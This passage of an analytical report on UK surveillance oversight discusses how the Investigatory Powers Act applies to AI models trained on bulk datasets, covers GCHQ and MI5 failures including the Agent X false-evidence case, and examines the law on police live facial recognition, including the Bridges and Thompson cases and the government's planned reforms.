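The first is training. An agency needs authorisation to hold the data, and under Part 7A its application must explain the intended use. But many of Part 7's safeguards apply when an analyst selects records to examine, and a developer training a model does not single anyone out. The finished model can also analyse data from other sources. GCHQ built its bilingual search tool with bulk personal datasets, then used it to search other data held under warrant. If an agency may use a dataset only for capability development, that limit clearly covers the dataset, but it is much less clear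 whether it covers later uses of the model.

The next stage is inference, which means running the trained model on new data. The Act regulates how the agency obtained that data and when an analyst may examine it, but it is less clear which rules apply to a score that software produces before an analyst is involved. Inference can also create sensitive information. Under Part 7A, an agency must deal with private material that an analyst discovers in a dataset. If a model infers from harmless posts that someone is Jewish or pregnant, the agency could argue that this duty does not apply because the dataset never contained that fact.

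Deletion is harder still. When a Part 7A authorisation ends, the agency must delete the dataset unless it obtains a new authorisation or a Part 7 warrant. But deleting the 40 million posts would not remove their influence on a model already trained on them. The posts have shaped the model's numerical settings, and language models can sometimes reproduce passages from their training text. The surest way to remove that influence is to retrain the model without the posts, which can be expensive.

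If a model can reproduce a person's address, a lawyer could argue that it still contains personal data and needs its own authorisation. The agency could reply that it holds a collection of numbers and no longer has a record of anyone. The Act does not settle this. IPCO could reduce the problem by requiring the agencies to record which datasets they used to train each model. When a dataset's authorisation ended, inspectors could then at least identify the models trained on it.

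## Errors, secrecy and false evidence under UK oversight

Inspectors, judges and a specialist tribunal oversee Britain's intelligence agencies. The best evidence of how well they do this comes from cases in which an agency made a serious mistake, several of which have become public since 2019.

### GCHQ's misidentifications

In its annual report for 2025, IPCO disclosed that flawed GCHQ intelligence had led the authorities to suspect innocent people of terrorism-related crime. Martin reported that GCHQ had misidentified selectors, such as phone numbers or online accounts, in "a small number of cases". The mistakes led to five stops at ports or airports under counter-terrorism powers, in which officers detained people, downloaded the contents of their devices and took biometric data. The main power of this kind, Schedule 7 to the Terrorism Act 2000, lets officers hold a traveller for up to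 six hours without any suspicion and makes it an offence to refuse to answer their questions.

The cause was a single internet application of a type that relatively few people use. It worked in an unusual way that GCHQ did not know about, which made the agency's method of discovering targets unreliable. IPCO did not name the application or explain further. Martin suggests that the application may have sent one user's traffic through other users' devices, which could make an innocent person appear to be in contact with a suspect.

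Suppose a man in Birmingham writes to a bomb-maker in Turkey on a messaging app that relays his message through a student's phone in Cardiff. GCHQ's records then show a connection between the student's phone and the bomb-maker's. The phones did connect, but the student has never heard of either man. If the app relays his messages through her phone every evening, she will seem to be in regular contact with a terrorist.

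An analyst who double-checked the student would look at the same records and see the same pattern. Collecting more data would make matters worse, because 30 evenings of false contact look more convincing than one. Ordinary testing might not help either, because a test on popular apps would miss a method's errors about people who use one obscure app, even if it were wrong about nearly all of them.

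IPCO called the technique a "target discovery methodology", and nothing published indicates that it used AI. But an AI model that ranked people by their contacts would make the same mistake if it used the same records, and could repeat it for many more people before anyone looked at the results.

IPCO concluded that GCHQ could not have foreseen the problem and had acted to limit the effects as soon as it knew. "Intelligence can sometimes simply be wrong," it wrote. GCHQ declined to comment. The conclusion is fair for this particular app, since no agency can analyse every minor program on the internet. But the general problem is much more familiar. The anonymity network Tor has passed its users' traffic through other people's computers for more than 20 years, so GCHQ could have expected that some app would eventually cause a similar error. It could have prepared by following up a random sample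 of the people its method identified and looking for anything the mistaken cases had in common. It could also have asked for evidence from a different kind of source before anyone was stopped. Whether it did either is not public.

Mistakes can also be hard to correct once they have spread to other systems. ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026) describes an unrelated case in which the data protection regulator reprimanded the Home Office because people had been wrongly detained for extra border checks on the basis of inaccurate records. A dedicated team had corrected errors in real time until October 2024, when a new system, Helios, replaced the old one. After that, only the owner of the original data could change a record. Staff had no dedicated way to report an error and were told to leave personal information out of their reports, which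 made it virtually impossible to identify whose record was wrong. In the first ten days they sent 87 requests to the old team, which could no longer act on them. Border officers did not get a temporary reporting system until October 2025.

### Thousands of missing devices

The same IPCO report criticised GCHQ for losing track of USB sticks, external hard drives, compact discs and memory cards. GCHQ uses such devices extensively and estimated that those missing numbered "in the thousands". Some of the missing devices may hold data that GCHQ obtained by interception or hacking under the Investigatory Powers Act. IPCO did not allege that any had reached a hostile state or criminals, and GCHQ would not tell Martin whether it knew of any unauthorised access to them.

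Sir Brian Leveson, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, said GCHQ still did not understand clearly enough how many devices it had lost, where they were and whether it could recover them. His office, IPCO, was "disappointed" by how long GCHQ had taken to investigate, given that the underlying issues had first come up several years earlier.

GCHQ presented the problem as poor record-keeping rather than lost devices. It accepted that its system for tracking the devices had not been "sufficiently robust" and said it had acted on all of IPCO's recommendations. According to Martin, GCHQ has since carried out a full audit. It is unclear whether the audit established how many devices are missing.

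Poor records are a serious problem in their own right. The law limits who may search intercepted data and how long an agency may keep it. Inspectors can check compliance with these limits on a central system that logs each search, but not on a memory card that nobody can find. If GCHQ deletes a dataset from its servers, neither it nor IPCO can be sure that no copy survives.

### Data MI5 should have deleted

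On 30 January 2023, in a case brought by Liberty and Privacy International, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled that between late 2014 and April 2019 MI5 had unlawfully held data obtained under surveillance warrants. MI5 lacked proper controls on reviewing and deleting the data, and senior staff knew of serious problems well before they told the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) in early 2019.

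The tribunal also found that the Home Office failed to make adequate enquiries from the end of 2016, despite having reason to suspect that something was wrong. Home secretaries therefore kept signing warrants without establishing that MI5 could handle the material lawfully. After the double lock came into force, judicial commissioners also approved some of these warrants, relying on what MI5 told them about its safeguards. The tribunal declared the conduct unlawful but declined to cancel the warrants or order MI5 to destroy the data, because of the risk to national security.

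### Neither confirm nor deny

The agencies' standard answer to questions about their secret work is that they can neither confirm nor deny it. This protects informants in particular. If a reporter asked MI5 whether any of four members of an extremist group worked for it, and MI5 denied it for three but declined to comment on the fourth, the group would know whom to suspect. The answer therefore has to be the same every time, even when a denial would be true and harmless.

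The policy has covered the interception of communications since the nineteenth century, according to Keenan and Basri, but it is not a law. In *HM Attorney General for England and Wales v BBC* (2025), the High Court rejected the idea that the policy exempts the government from the ordinary duties of a party in court. The government must justify the secrecy in each case and tell the judges, privately if necessary, about any time it has already departed from the policy.

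If the government succeeds, the court hears part of the case without the other side. Special advocates, who are lawyers with security clearance, represent the excluded person's interests, which reduces the unfairness but does not remove it. The person who knows most about the events may not be there to contradict the agency's account, so the judges depend heavily on the agency telling the truth.

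The policy also affects people like the travellers stopped because of GCHQ's error. They know that officers stopped them, but if they ask whether GCHQ supplied the reason, they should expect the standard answer.

### False evidence about Agent X

MI5 misled both IPCO and the Investigatory Powers Tribunal in the case of a neo-Nazi informant known as X. The case did not involve bulk data, but both bodies also oversee the bulk powers.

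The BBC alleged that X had abused two female partners, and that he had tried to terrorise and control one of them, known as Beth, by telling her he worked for MI5. In June 2020 MI5's head of communications told the BBC journalist Daniel De Simone that X was an agent, while trying to persuade him to drop a story. In January 2022 the government went to the High Court to stop the BBC from broadcasting a programme about X. An MI5 deputy director, Witness A, falsely stated that MI5 had neither confirmed nor denied X's role to De Simone. The false statement helped the government to have parts of the case heard in secret, and MI5 later relied on it against Beth in the tribunal.

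IPCO had the truth within a few months. A chronology published by IPCO (2025) shows how it lost it again:

1. In August 2022 inspectors examined the case, found several breaches of the rules and concluded from MI5's files that it had told the BBC about X.
2. In February 2023 IPCO sent MI5 a draft report to check for factual errors. MI5 firmly denied having made the disclosure.
3. In December 2023 Leveson explained the inspectors' reasoning and asked for documents from the time. MI5 could not produce any, but sent copies of the evidence it had prepared for the High Court.
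4. IPCO removed the finding, and sent MI5 the final report in March 2024.

The High Court evidence contained the same false account, so IPCO was treating one MI5 statement as support for another. De Simone had told the court in February 2022 that Witness A's version differed from his own recollection in various respects, but IPCO's final report still described De Simone's statement as confirming that MI5 had not disclosed X's role. According to the BBC's *MI5 misled watchdog about neo-Nazi spy case*, IPCO accepted that this description was its own interpretation and attributed two other falsehoods in the report to MI5's assurances.

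IPCO argues that the disclosure was not material to its inspection, because MI5 had broken the rules anyway by failing to keep a proper record of such an important decision. The final report did criticise MI5 for that. But IPCO could not prove its case because the record was missing, so MI5 benefited from its failure to keep one.

In late 2024 De Simone produced notes and recordings of his conversations with MI5, and in January 2025 MI5 apologised to the High Court. Its new witnesses did not mention the dispute with IPCO, even in the secret part of the case. The judge learned of the dispute only after he made MI5 hand over another document that referred to it.

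### The inquiry and the government's response

On 2 July 2025 the High Court ruled that MI5 had misled two courts, the special advocates and IPCO. MI5 had already commissioned two investigations, one internal and one by Sir Jonathan Jones, a former head of the government's legal service. Both attributed the false evidence to a series of mistakes and found no deliberate attempt to mislead. The judges said serious procedural flaws made the investigations' conclusions unreliable, and called for another investigation under the Investigatory Powers Commissioner.

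The tribunal agreed later that month. Beth's lawyers explain in the Centre for Women's Justice's *CWJ response to Investigatory Powers Tribunal’s judgment on MI5’s false evidence* that the false account had led the tribunal to wrongly decide that MI5 could present its defence in secret, and that MI5 had also failed to disclose several internal policies. The Justice Gap reported that MI5 settled her claim in March 2026 with a private apology and confidential damages, without admitting liability.

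Leveson's deputy, Sir John Goldring, led the new investigation, and Leveson published the report on 16 July 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Irwin Mitchell, *MI5, Agent X and False Evidence to the Courts* (2026), Goldring concluded that MI5's false account rested on "lies" that one senior officer had told repeatedly, and that another officer had misrepresented what he had been told. Others at MI5 had known about the disclosure and let the false account stand. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) adds that X's file contained evidence that should have prompted questions, and that MI5's lawyers had not explained the duty of disclosure to the officers who supplied information for its witness statements. Leveson said that "failings of candour undermine the entire basis of oversight and accountability."

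The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, promised "urgent action" to strengthen oversight of MI5, according to ABC News' *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts* (2026). MI5's head, Sir Ken McCallum, accepted that the failings were serious and has started a programme of changes, which IPCO will inspect.

On 3 November 2026 the High Court decided not to start contempt proceedings against MI5, its head or any officer, saying that proceedings would not be in the public interest. The judges left open a prosecution if the police found enough evidence of a crime such as perverting the course of justice, according to Reuters' *UK spy agency MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence* (2026). Green (2026), in *Spies and judges*, criticised the court for deciding that it was "not in the public interest to hold the security service to account". That criticism is a little harsh,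 because Goldring's findings are public and a prosecution remains possible. Even so, an officer deciding whether to correct a false statement now knows that the court took no action of its own in a case this bad.

### The notice to Apple

The government suffered another defeat over its secrecy policy in November 2026, in a case about encryption. Under section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act, a minister can give a phone or internet company a technical capability notice. Keenan and Basri explain that the notice obliges the company to build and maintain the ability to help with warrants, but does not itself authorise any surveillance. That ability can include removing encryption that the company itself applied. The company must not reveal that it has received a notice without the minister's permission.

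In early 2025 the Washington Post reported that the home secretary had served Apple with one of these notices. It concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts a customer's iCloud storage so that even Apple cannot read it. The notice reportedly required Apple to make such data accessible, wherever in the world the customer was. Apple instead withdrew the setting from Britain and challenged the notice in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. People in Britain who had not already turned the setting on still cannot use it.

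The government defends such notices on the grounds that a warrant to read a suspect's messages is of little use if the company holding them cannot unlock them. The main objection is that Apple cannot build a way in that works only for warrants. Once a way in exists, a hacker or another government may find it, and every customer is less secure.

The government wanted to keep the existence of Apple's case secret, but the tribunal refused in April 2025. The tribunal later dismissed Apple's claim after a "change of circumstances", and Apple brought a new one in July 2026. Keenan and Basri infer that the government had replaced or substantially changed the notice under pressure from the United States. Privacy International, Liberty and two individuals brought a separate claim.

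By then the order had been in the news for well over a year, but the government still refused to confirm or deny it. On 19 November 2026 the tribunal rejected the argument that confirmation would damage national security, and stated in its judgment that Apple had received a notice. It accepted that courts should normally defer to the government's view of such risks. But it relied on the Agent X judgment of 2025, in which the High Court had said that this deference depends on judges having confidence in how officials prepare their assessments. MI5's false evidence about an informant may therefore have helped weaken the government's position in the iCloud case.

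The ruling did not decide whether the notice is lawful, and the tribunal will hear crucial parts of that argument in private. Another check on these notices has been unreliable. A company that objects to a notice can ask for a review, which involves a judicial commissioner and the expert Technical Advisory Board. Computer Weekly found that the Home Office had failed to renew the board members' contracts, according to its *Top 10 surveillance journalism and encryption stories of 2025*.

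### IPCO's workload and error counts

IPCO oversees more than 600 public authorities, from MI5 to local councils. Most of its work by volume is deciding requests for communications data, which rose by 31.5% between 2020 and 2024. In 2025 it received 349,097 applications, or more than 950 a day, and authorised 316,961, according to EconoTimes. If IPCO had spent its whole 2025/26 budget of £15.31 million on these applications, it would have had about £44 for each and nothing left for inspections.

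Since 2017, IPCO has also taken on at least eight new responsibilities, including the two new regimes for bulk personal datasets, without additional funding. To save money, it has reduced the number of judicial commissioners and the days they work, and it carries out more inspections remotely. Remote inspection may be adequate for checking a council's paperwork, but it would be poorly suited to looking for missing physical items such as memory cards.

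Lack of access can hinder oversight, as can lack of money. In 2023 the foreign secretary refused to let the commissioner, Leveson, see certain documents, the first refusal by any public authority. Leveson challenged the decision and obtained them in September 2024. Parliament's watchdog, the Intelligence and Security Committee, has had similar difficulties. In its *ISC Annual Report 2023–2025 Press Notice* (2025), it refers to the "long-standing inadequacy" of its resources and remit but welcomes the first signs of action.

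IPCO recorded no serious errors in 2024 and four in 2025. These figures are much too low to measure how often surveillance goes wrong, because an error counts as serious only if it caused someone significant prejudice or harm, and IPCO relies on the authorities to report many of their own errors. In 2024 the intelligence agencies and the National Crime Agency reported more errors than the year before, which could mean that they made more mistakes or became better at admitting them.

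The legal definition of an error also leaves out mistakes made while complying with the law, which matter greatly for automated analysis. The Act requires the commissioner to tell the victim of a serious error about it if this is in the public interest, so that she can go to the tribunal. But if GCHQ follows every rule and its method still picks out the wrong person, there may be no error in the legal sense, in which case nobody has to tell her.

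### How the failures came out

Leveson wrote in IPCO's 2024 report that overseers in other countries regard the British system as a benchmark. Considerable evidence supports him. The public knows about GCHQ's misidentifications and missing devices because IPCO published them. IPCO's inspectors were right about X two years before De Simone produced his recordings, and Goldring identified lies where MI5's own investigations had found only mistakes.

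The delays are harder to defend. MI5 held data unlawfully for more than four years, and its false account of X went uncorrected in the courts for three. IPCO had not looked at X's case until MI5 wrote to it in January 2022 about the BBC's interest. The High Court said it discovered the false evidence only because De Simone later produced his notes and recordings, and most people who deal with an intelligence agency do not record their calls.

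The tribunal can provide a real remedy to people who reach it. In July 2026, MI5 and the Police Service of Northern Ireland had to pay damages to a former BBC journalist after repeated attempts to identify his sources, according to Computer Weekly's *MI5 and PSNI ordered to pay damages to BBC journalist Vincent Kearney* (2026). But he and Beth both had unusually good reason to suspect what had happened to them.

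IPCO seems good at finding faults that leave traces, such as a missing form or a file kept too long. It did much worse when MI5 insisted on something untrue and no record existed to disprove it. Automated analysis can also produce a wrong answer even when the records are complete and the staff are honest, as in GCHQ's misidentifications. Inspectors who checked only whether each search had a proper written reason would probably have approved those searches.

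To find such mistakes, inspectors would have to follow up random samples of a system's results. They would also need logs that the agency's staff could not alter, to avoid relying on the agency's assurances. IPCO would need more technical staff for this, but its latest published budget was smaller than the one before.

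## The law on live facial recognition by UK police

Police use live facial recognition openly, while the intelligence agencies carry out their searches in secret. They put up signs, park marked vans nearby and announce most deployments in advance, so people whom officers stop by mistake at least know that it happened. But no Act of Parliament deals specifically with the technology, and police forces have largely written their own rules for it.

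### From watchlist to deletion

London's Metropolitan Police, known as the Met, has used live facial recognition since 2016 and made it a routine tool in January 2020. Two High Court judges, Holgate and Farbey (2026), in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, describe how a deployment works:

1. Officers put together a watchlist of photographs of people they want to find. Software converts each face into a template, a set of numbers representing its features.
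2. A camera, usually a movable one, films a public place. It captures usable faces in only part of its view, called the zone of recognition.
3. The software makes a template of every face in that zone and compares it with the templates on the watchlist. Each comparison produces a similarity score.
4. If a score passes a set threshold, the system alerts the officers.
5. A trained officer compares the two pictures and decides whether the match is plausible and whether to approach the person.
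6. If there is no alert, the system deletes the passer-by's template at once and blurs the face in the footage that officers see. The police delete the watchlist within 24 hours and, with some exceptions, the footage within 31 days.

The Met has used a threshold of 0.64 since July 2024. The score measures how alike the templates of two pictures are, so 0.64 does not mean a 64% chance that the pictures show the same person. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but makes the system miss more people on the list, such as a wanted man who has aged ten years since his photograph.

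Under the Met's policy, an officer will generally speak to the person after an alert, but the alert alone does not justify arresting, searching or detaining them.

Between September 2024 and May 2025 the Met carried out 130 deployments and scanned about 1.7 million faces, or roughly 13,100 per deployment. The average watchlist had 15,537 entries, more than the average number of faces scanned per deployment.

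### Why the police don't need a warrant

Under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, police need authorisation for covert surveillance, which the Act defines as surveillance carried out in a way meant to keep people unaware of it. Police use signs and marked vans when they deploy live facial recognition, so it falls outside that definition and no minister or judicial commissioner has to approve it. The Met may skip advance notice in urgent cases or to protect an intelligence source, but it must still tell people at the scene that the technology is in use.

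The police rely on the common law, the rules that judges have developed case by case, for their power to use live facial recognition. Officers have a common-law duty to prevent and detect crime, which allows them to photograph people in public and make reasonable use of the pictures. They need a statute for "intrusive methods" such as entering a home, taking fingerprints or collecting DNA. The High Court decided in 2019 that facial recognition is not intrusive in this sense because it involves no physical contact or entry. The claimants in the latest case did not dispute that.

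This test is poorly suited to facial recognition, because the lack of physical contact that makes the method lawful without a statute also makes it possible to use on crowds. An officer taking fingerprints has to hold the person's hand, so the person knows it is happening and the officer can fingerprint only a few people an hour. A face template can also identify someone, but a camera outside a shopping centre in Shepherd's Bush collected about 97 templates a minute one day in November 2024.

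Three statutes limit how the police can use live facial recognition. The Data Protection Act 2018 treats biometric data as sensitive and allows the police to process it only under strict conditions. The Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to consider how their work affects people of different races and sexes, among other groups. The Human Rights Act 1998 lets people enforce the European Convention on Human Rights in British courts. None of them specifies who may be on a watchlist or where the police may place cameras.

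### Bridges v South Wales Police

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was near South Wales Police's facial recognition cameras in Cardiff while Christmas shopping in 2017 and at a protest outside an arms fair in 2018. He was not on a watchlist and nobody stopped him. The High Court rejected his challenge in 2019, but on 11 August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour, finding three faults in the force's use of the technology, in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). Tomlinson (2020), in *Case Law, R (on the application of Bridges) v Chief Constable*, called it the first successful legal challenge to the technology.

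The most important problem was that officers had too much discretion. The force's documents allowed them to put suspects, people wanted on warrants and vulnerable people on a watchlist. Those categories were clear enough, but officers could also add "other persons where intelligence is required", which might mean a suspect's sister or a journalist who had interviewed him. The documents contained no criteria for choosing locations. The force's use of the cameras was therefore not "in accordance with the law", as Article 8 of the Convention requires.

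The force's data protection impact assessment, which should set out the risks of using personal data and how to reduce them, was also deficient. It did not properly address the risks of giving officers so much freedom to choose whom to look for and where.

The third fault was that South Wales Police had never tried to find out, itself or through an independent tester, whether the software made more mistakes about women or ethnic minorities. The supplier, citing commercial confidentiality, would not reveal details of the faces it had used to train the software. The judges understood the supplier's reasons but held that the force still had to meet its own equality duty. They had no clear evidence that the software was biased, but the force had broken the law by failing to check. This is one of the few surveillance rulings in which judges required the authorities to investigate how well a tool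 works.

Bridges lost on proportionality. The judges considered the effect on him negligible because the system deleted his template almost instantly, and they refused to give that effect more weight just because the cameras had affected many other people in the same way. Two months later, by contrast, the EU's Court of Justice treated the French traffic-scanning algorithms as a particularly serious interference because they checked everybody's data. On the British approach, scanning a million people is hardly more serious than scanning one, so someone who merely walked past a camera would find it very difficult to win.

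The judgment left police forces free to keep using the technology if they wrote clearer policies. The judges did not want to dictate what those policies should contain.

### Shaun Thompson's misidentification

Shaun Thompson, a 39-year-old Black Londoner, volunteers with Street Fathers, a group that tries to keep young people away from violence. On 23 February 2024 he walked past a Met camera near London Bridge station, and the system matched him with his brother, whom a court wanted for breaching bail. The brother was accused of causing grievous bodily harm to Thompson.

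The officers doubted that they had the right man, but still questioned him and made him prove who he was. When he refused to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. They let him go after checking police records about his brother and seeing a picture of his passport on his phone. *Facial recognition fight*, by Big Brother Watch, the campaign group supporting his case, quotes him calling the technology "stop and search on steroids".

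The software's mistake is understandable, since brothers often look alike. The officers' conduct is more worrying, because a human check is supposed to protect people from such mistakes. The officers had the right doubt, but Thompson still had to prove his innocence.

Thompson brought a claim in May 2024 with Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, who said she had stayed away from a protest at the King's coronation because the Met was using facial recognition there. The Met had already begun reviewing its rules and published a new policy that September. It then settled the part of the claim about the old policy and paid Thompson. He therefore got a remedy, unlike almost everyone in the bulk surveillance cases, but no court ruled on whether the officers had treated him lawfully.

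### Why the 2024 policy passed

The rest of the claim went ahead against the new policy. The claimants accepted that the police may use live facial recognition in principle, but argued that the policy gave officers so much freedom to choose locations that it was not "in accordance with the law". They argued that it breached the rights to free expression and assembly for the same reason.

On 21 April 2026 Holgate and Farbey dismissed the claim. They held that a power can be broad without being arbitrary, as long as rules prevent officials from using it on a whim. The policy allows the Met to use the cameras only in the following circumstances:

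| Reason for the deployment | Where cameras may go | Who may be on the watchlist |
|---|---|---|
| Crime hotspot | In or on the way to a small area with high or fast-rising crime for that part of London | Suspects in the main types of crime found there, suspects in serious crime, people wanted by the courts, and some people under court orders or supervision |
| Missing person hotspot | In or on the way to an area where missing people are likely to be | All missing people the Met is looking for |
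| Protecting vital infrastructure, or a public event under threat | At or near the site | People with terrorism convictions, suspects who threaten public safety, people banned from the area and others |
| Specific intelligence | Where a particular person is likely to be | That person, who may be a suspect, a missing or vulnerable person, or a victim of serious crime |

An officer must apply in writing, with assessments of the effects on equality, data protection and the local community. A senior officer must then decide whether the deployment is proportionate, considering alternatives and any sensitive places nearby, such as clinics, mosques, schools and polling stations. The judges contrasted these requirements with a stop-and-search power that the Strasbourg court ruled against in 2010 because officers could use it on a hunch.

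The policy is a clear improvement on the South Wales documents. But the applicant, the person who approves the application and everyone on the board that supervises the programme all work for the Met. The Strasbourg court requires independent approval for bulk interception, but the British courts have not required it for scanning faces, partly because they consider scanning much less intrusive and because the police do it openly.

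### How much of London is a hotspot?

Most of the argument was about crime hotspots. The Met divides London into hexagons 400 metres from corner to corner. It scores each one on the number of crimes over three years, the harm they caused and the number of days on which they happened. A hexagon counts as a hotspot if its crime rate, or the rate at which crime is rising, is in the top quarter for its police district. Because hexagons are compared only with others in the same district, even the safest district will always have hotspots.

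Martin Utley, a professor at University College London, calculated for the claimants that the Met could put cameras in 85% of its area, counting hotspots and the routes into them. He later cut this to 62% after looking only at roads and paths. The Met's figure was 7.6%, after it excluded private buildings, rivers and other places where it could not put a camera. It did not include access routes, so the estimates measure different things.

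The judges refused to admit Utley's reports. They reasoned that a policy could be clear or arbitrary whether it covered most of London or a single street. That reasoning correctly answered the claim before them. But a Londoner who wants to know whether she can cross the city without being scanned needs a figure like Utley's, and it is little help to her to know that the rules are clear.

The claimants also argued that letting officers identify hotspots from "operational experience" was too subjective. The judges accepted the Met's explanation that the term meant the force's collective knowledge of policing London, which officers had to apply to the specific question of whether an area was in the top quarter.

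The claimants also argued that the watchlists had little to do with the locations, so a burglar from Kingston could be on the list for a camera in Walthamstow. Computer Weekly reported that they complained that the Met had used the same lists in different hotspots on the same day, and that it counts a crime as "serious" if it could lead to a year or more in prison. The judges found a sufficient link between a hotspot and people suspected of the main offences there. They accepted that serious offenders and people wanted by the courts had no such link, but reasoned that adding their names to a list did not increase the intrusion on innocent passers-by.

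That reasoning is wrong about false matches, because every extra face on a watchlist is another that a stranger might resemble. In the laboratory tests that the judges cited, a list of 10,000 faces produced roughly ten times as many false matches as a list of 1,000.

The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which intervened in the case, urged the judges to treat the technology as more intrusive than the court had in Bridges in 2020. The judges replied that nothing material had changed since then. The basic method is the same, but South Wales Police's watchlists typically held 400 to 800 people, while the Met's now average more than 15,000.

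### What the judges said about discrimination

Thompson feared that the Met often sends its cameras to places with larger Black communities. The judges accepted that a policy with discriminatory effects could fail the legal test, but said his lawyers had "no more than faintly asserted" the risk of discrimination. The lawyers had not argued that the Met had breached its equality duty, one of the three grounds on which Bridges had won. The judges therefore found only that nobody had properly argued that the Met's choice of locations was unfair, not that the choice was fair.

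The equality duty would have been a natural basis for that case, because software that works equally well on every face can still affect some groups more. If the Met sends its cameras to a mostly Black neighbourhood three times as often as to a mostly white one, Black residents will be scanned and mistakenly stopped more often, even if the error rate is the same for both groups. Hotspots depend partly on recorded crime, which reflects where officers patrol as well as where people offend.

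### The questions still open

William Page of Birmingham Law School, writing on the legal blog Inforrm, called the discrimination argument a missed opportunity and listed other questions the narrow claim left undecided. The judges did not consider whether the Met's use of facial recognition is necessary, or whether any particular deployment was proportionate. They noticed that some watchlists were exactly the same size, which suggested the Met had reused them, but said this concerned how officers applied the policy rather than whether the policy was clear.

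They also declined to consider permanent cameras, saying this would require speculating about the future. The Met had been testing fixed cameras in Croydon since October 2025, three months before the hearing. In October 2026, Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026), a news digest, reported plans for permanent cameras on Oxford Street from December. A permanent camera makes it harder to treat each scan as a brief, isolated event, because someone who works on the street may pass it twice a day for years and can't easily avoid it, even with excellent signs.

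Thompson has said he intends to appeal, and Big Brother Watch is campaigning in support. It is unclear whether a court has given him permission to appeal. An appeal might change the ruling on whether the policy is clear enough, but he would struggle to introduce arguments about necessity or discrimination that his lawyers did not develop the first time.

### The government's plan

The government had meanwhile decided that the existing law was inadequate. It opened a consultation in December 2025, and on 4 November 2026 it announced its conclusions in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, compared the technology's importance for catching criminals to that of DNA matching, but accepted that it needed clear laws. The main proposals are:

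- **A specific law.** Police use would have to be proportionate and led by intelligence, so that officers use the cameras only when they believe wanted people could be in the area.
- **A new watchdog.** It would check whether forces follow the rules and, in extreme cases, could ask a court for an injunction to stop a force from using the technology.
- **Tests for bias.** Independent testers would have to check any such technology for bias by age, gender or race.
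- **Two codes of practice.** One would bind the police, and a separate one would cover businesses, such as shops that use facial recognition against thieves.

According to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the rules would cover facial recognition, other biometrics and similar technologies, and would apply to other public bodies as well as the police. The watchdog would take over and expand the work of existing overseers. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) adds that the framework would apply in England and Wales, and public bodies could also use the technology for some safeguarding work.

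The proposal on bias would improve the law by making the lesson of Bridges an explicit rule for every force. It would be stronger if the law also set a maximum difference in error rates between groups and required tests under the conditions in which officers use the cameras. Testing the software would not show whether the police use the cameras more in some communities than in others.

The requirement to believe that wanted people "could be present" looks weak, because with 15,000 people on a watchlist, an officer could honestly believe that about almost any busy street in London. In 2019, Bridges's lawyers asked for a stricter rule that would require reasonable suspicion, or a real probability, that the people the police sought might be there. The courts decided that the Convention did not require this rule, but Parliament could still adopt it.

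An injunction is a strong sanction because a force that defies one is in contempt of court. But to get one, the watchdog would first have to discover the problem, which requires access to watchlists, logs and test results, and then persuade a judge. The November announcement also does not mention independent approval before a deployment.

### Responses to the plan

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, officially oversees this field. In his *Response to Home Office Consultation*, he argued that voluntary standards and self-regulation could not be relied on to protect human rights. In his later *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), published on 17 November, he welcomed the government's proposals and noted that he had seen forces using the technology in different ways.

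Webster also said the government had not explained how it would define necessity and proportionality, who would decide whether a particular technology was acceptable, or whether the watchdog would have enough money and expertise. It had also not said which safeguards would be in the Act and which in the code of practice. This matters because ministers can usually change a code more easily than an Act.

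The Information Commissioner's Office had also asked for clearer statutory limits and stricter proportionality tests, according to MLex's *UK police facial-recognition use needs tighter rules, privacy watchdog says* (2026).

Civil liberties groups agree that the current law is inadequate but disagree about how much use of live facial recognition a new law should allow. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* argues for prohibiting the technology in most cases. Liberty's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* would permit it for a short list of purposes set by Parliament, with independent authorisation. In May 2026, Liberty (2026) welcomed the government's commitment to a dedicated law, but said the safeguards should have been in place before police deployed the cameras in town centres.

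Liberty's complaint about timing is fair. The Met had used the technology for ten years by then, and the government has paid to triple the number of vans available to forces in England and Wales before Parliament has voted on the rules. Scotland intends to establish that police use is lawful before any deployment, as Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (2026) reported in June.

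The code for businesses addresses a gap in the original consultation, which focused on law enforcement. Page (2026) argued in *Two cameras, two rules* that the law should also cover private users because their cameras scan people in public places too. If a supermarket wrongly lists a shopper as a thief, she may have to buy her food elsewhere, even though she has never dealt with the police. Webster asked how anyone would enforce the code against businesses, and the government has not yet explained this.

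The government plans to make these changes through the Police Reform Bill. On 17 November, Webster was still waiting for ministers to put the bill before Parliament. Until it becomes law, the police will continue to rely on the common law and their own policies.

### Immigration and the spread to new purposes

The Met's list of offences for hotspot watchlists already includes immigration offences, alongside theft, violence and terrorism. If officers decide that immigration offences are among the main types of crime in a hotspot, they can add people the local police are seeking for those offences. These could include a former student whom the police reasonably suspect of knowingly overstaying her visa, which is a crime. Officers could not add everyone whose visa had expired, because the policy requires reasonable grounds to suspect each person of an offence.

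That limit is only in the Met's own policy, which the Met could rewrite and which does not bind the Home Office's immigration officers. The planned framework would cover law enforcement and other public bodies, so it might allow immigration officers to use the technology for their own purposes. The November announcement focused on rapists, violent offenders and other wanted criminals, and did not mention immigration.

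Police already use the cameras for more than finding wanted people. The Home Office says that at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2026 they stopped 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching restrictions or registration rules. Many people would support such checks, but most of the stops did not lead to an arrest for a breach. Immigration checks could spread in a similar way, because adding another group to the watchlist takes little extra effort once the cameras are in place. If Parliament put Liberty's proposed list of purposes in the Act, ministers would have to return to Parliament to add immigration checks.

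## Accuracy, bias and benefits of police facial recognition

The similarity threshold a police force sets for alerts affects how many wanted people the system misses and how many people officers may stop by mistake.

### How thresholds and watchlists affect errors

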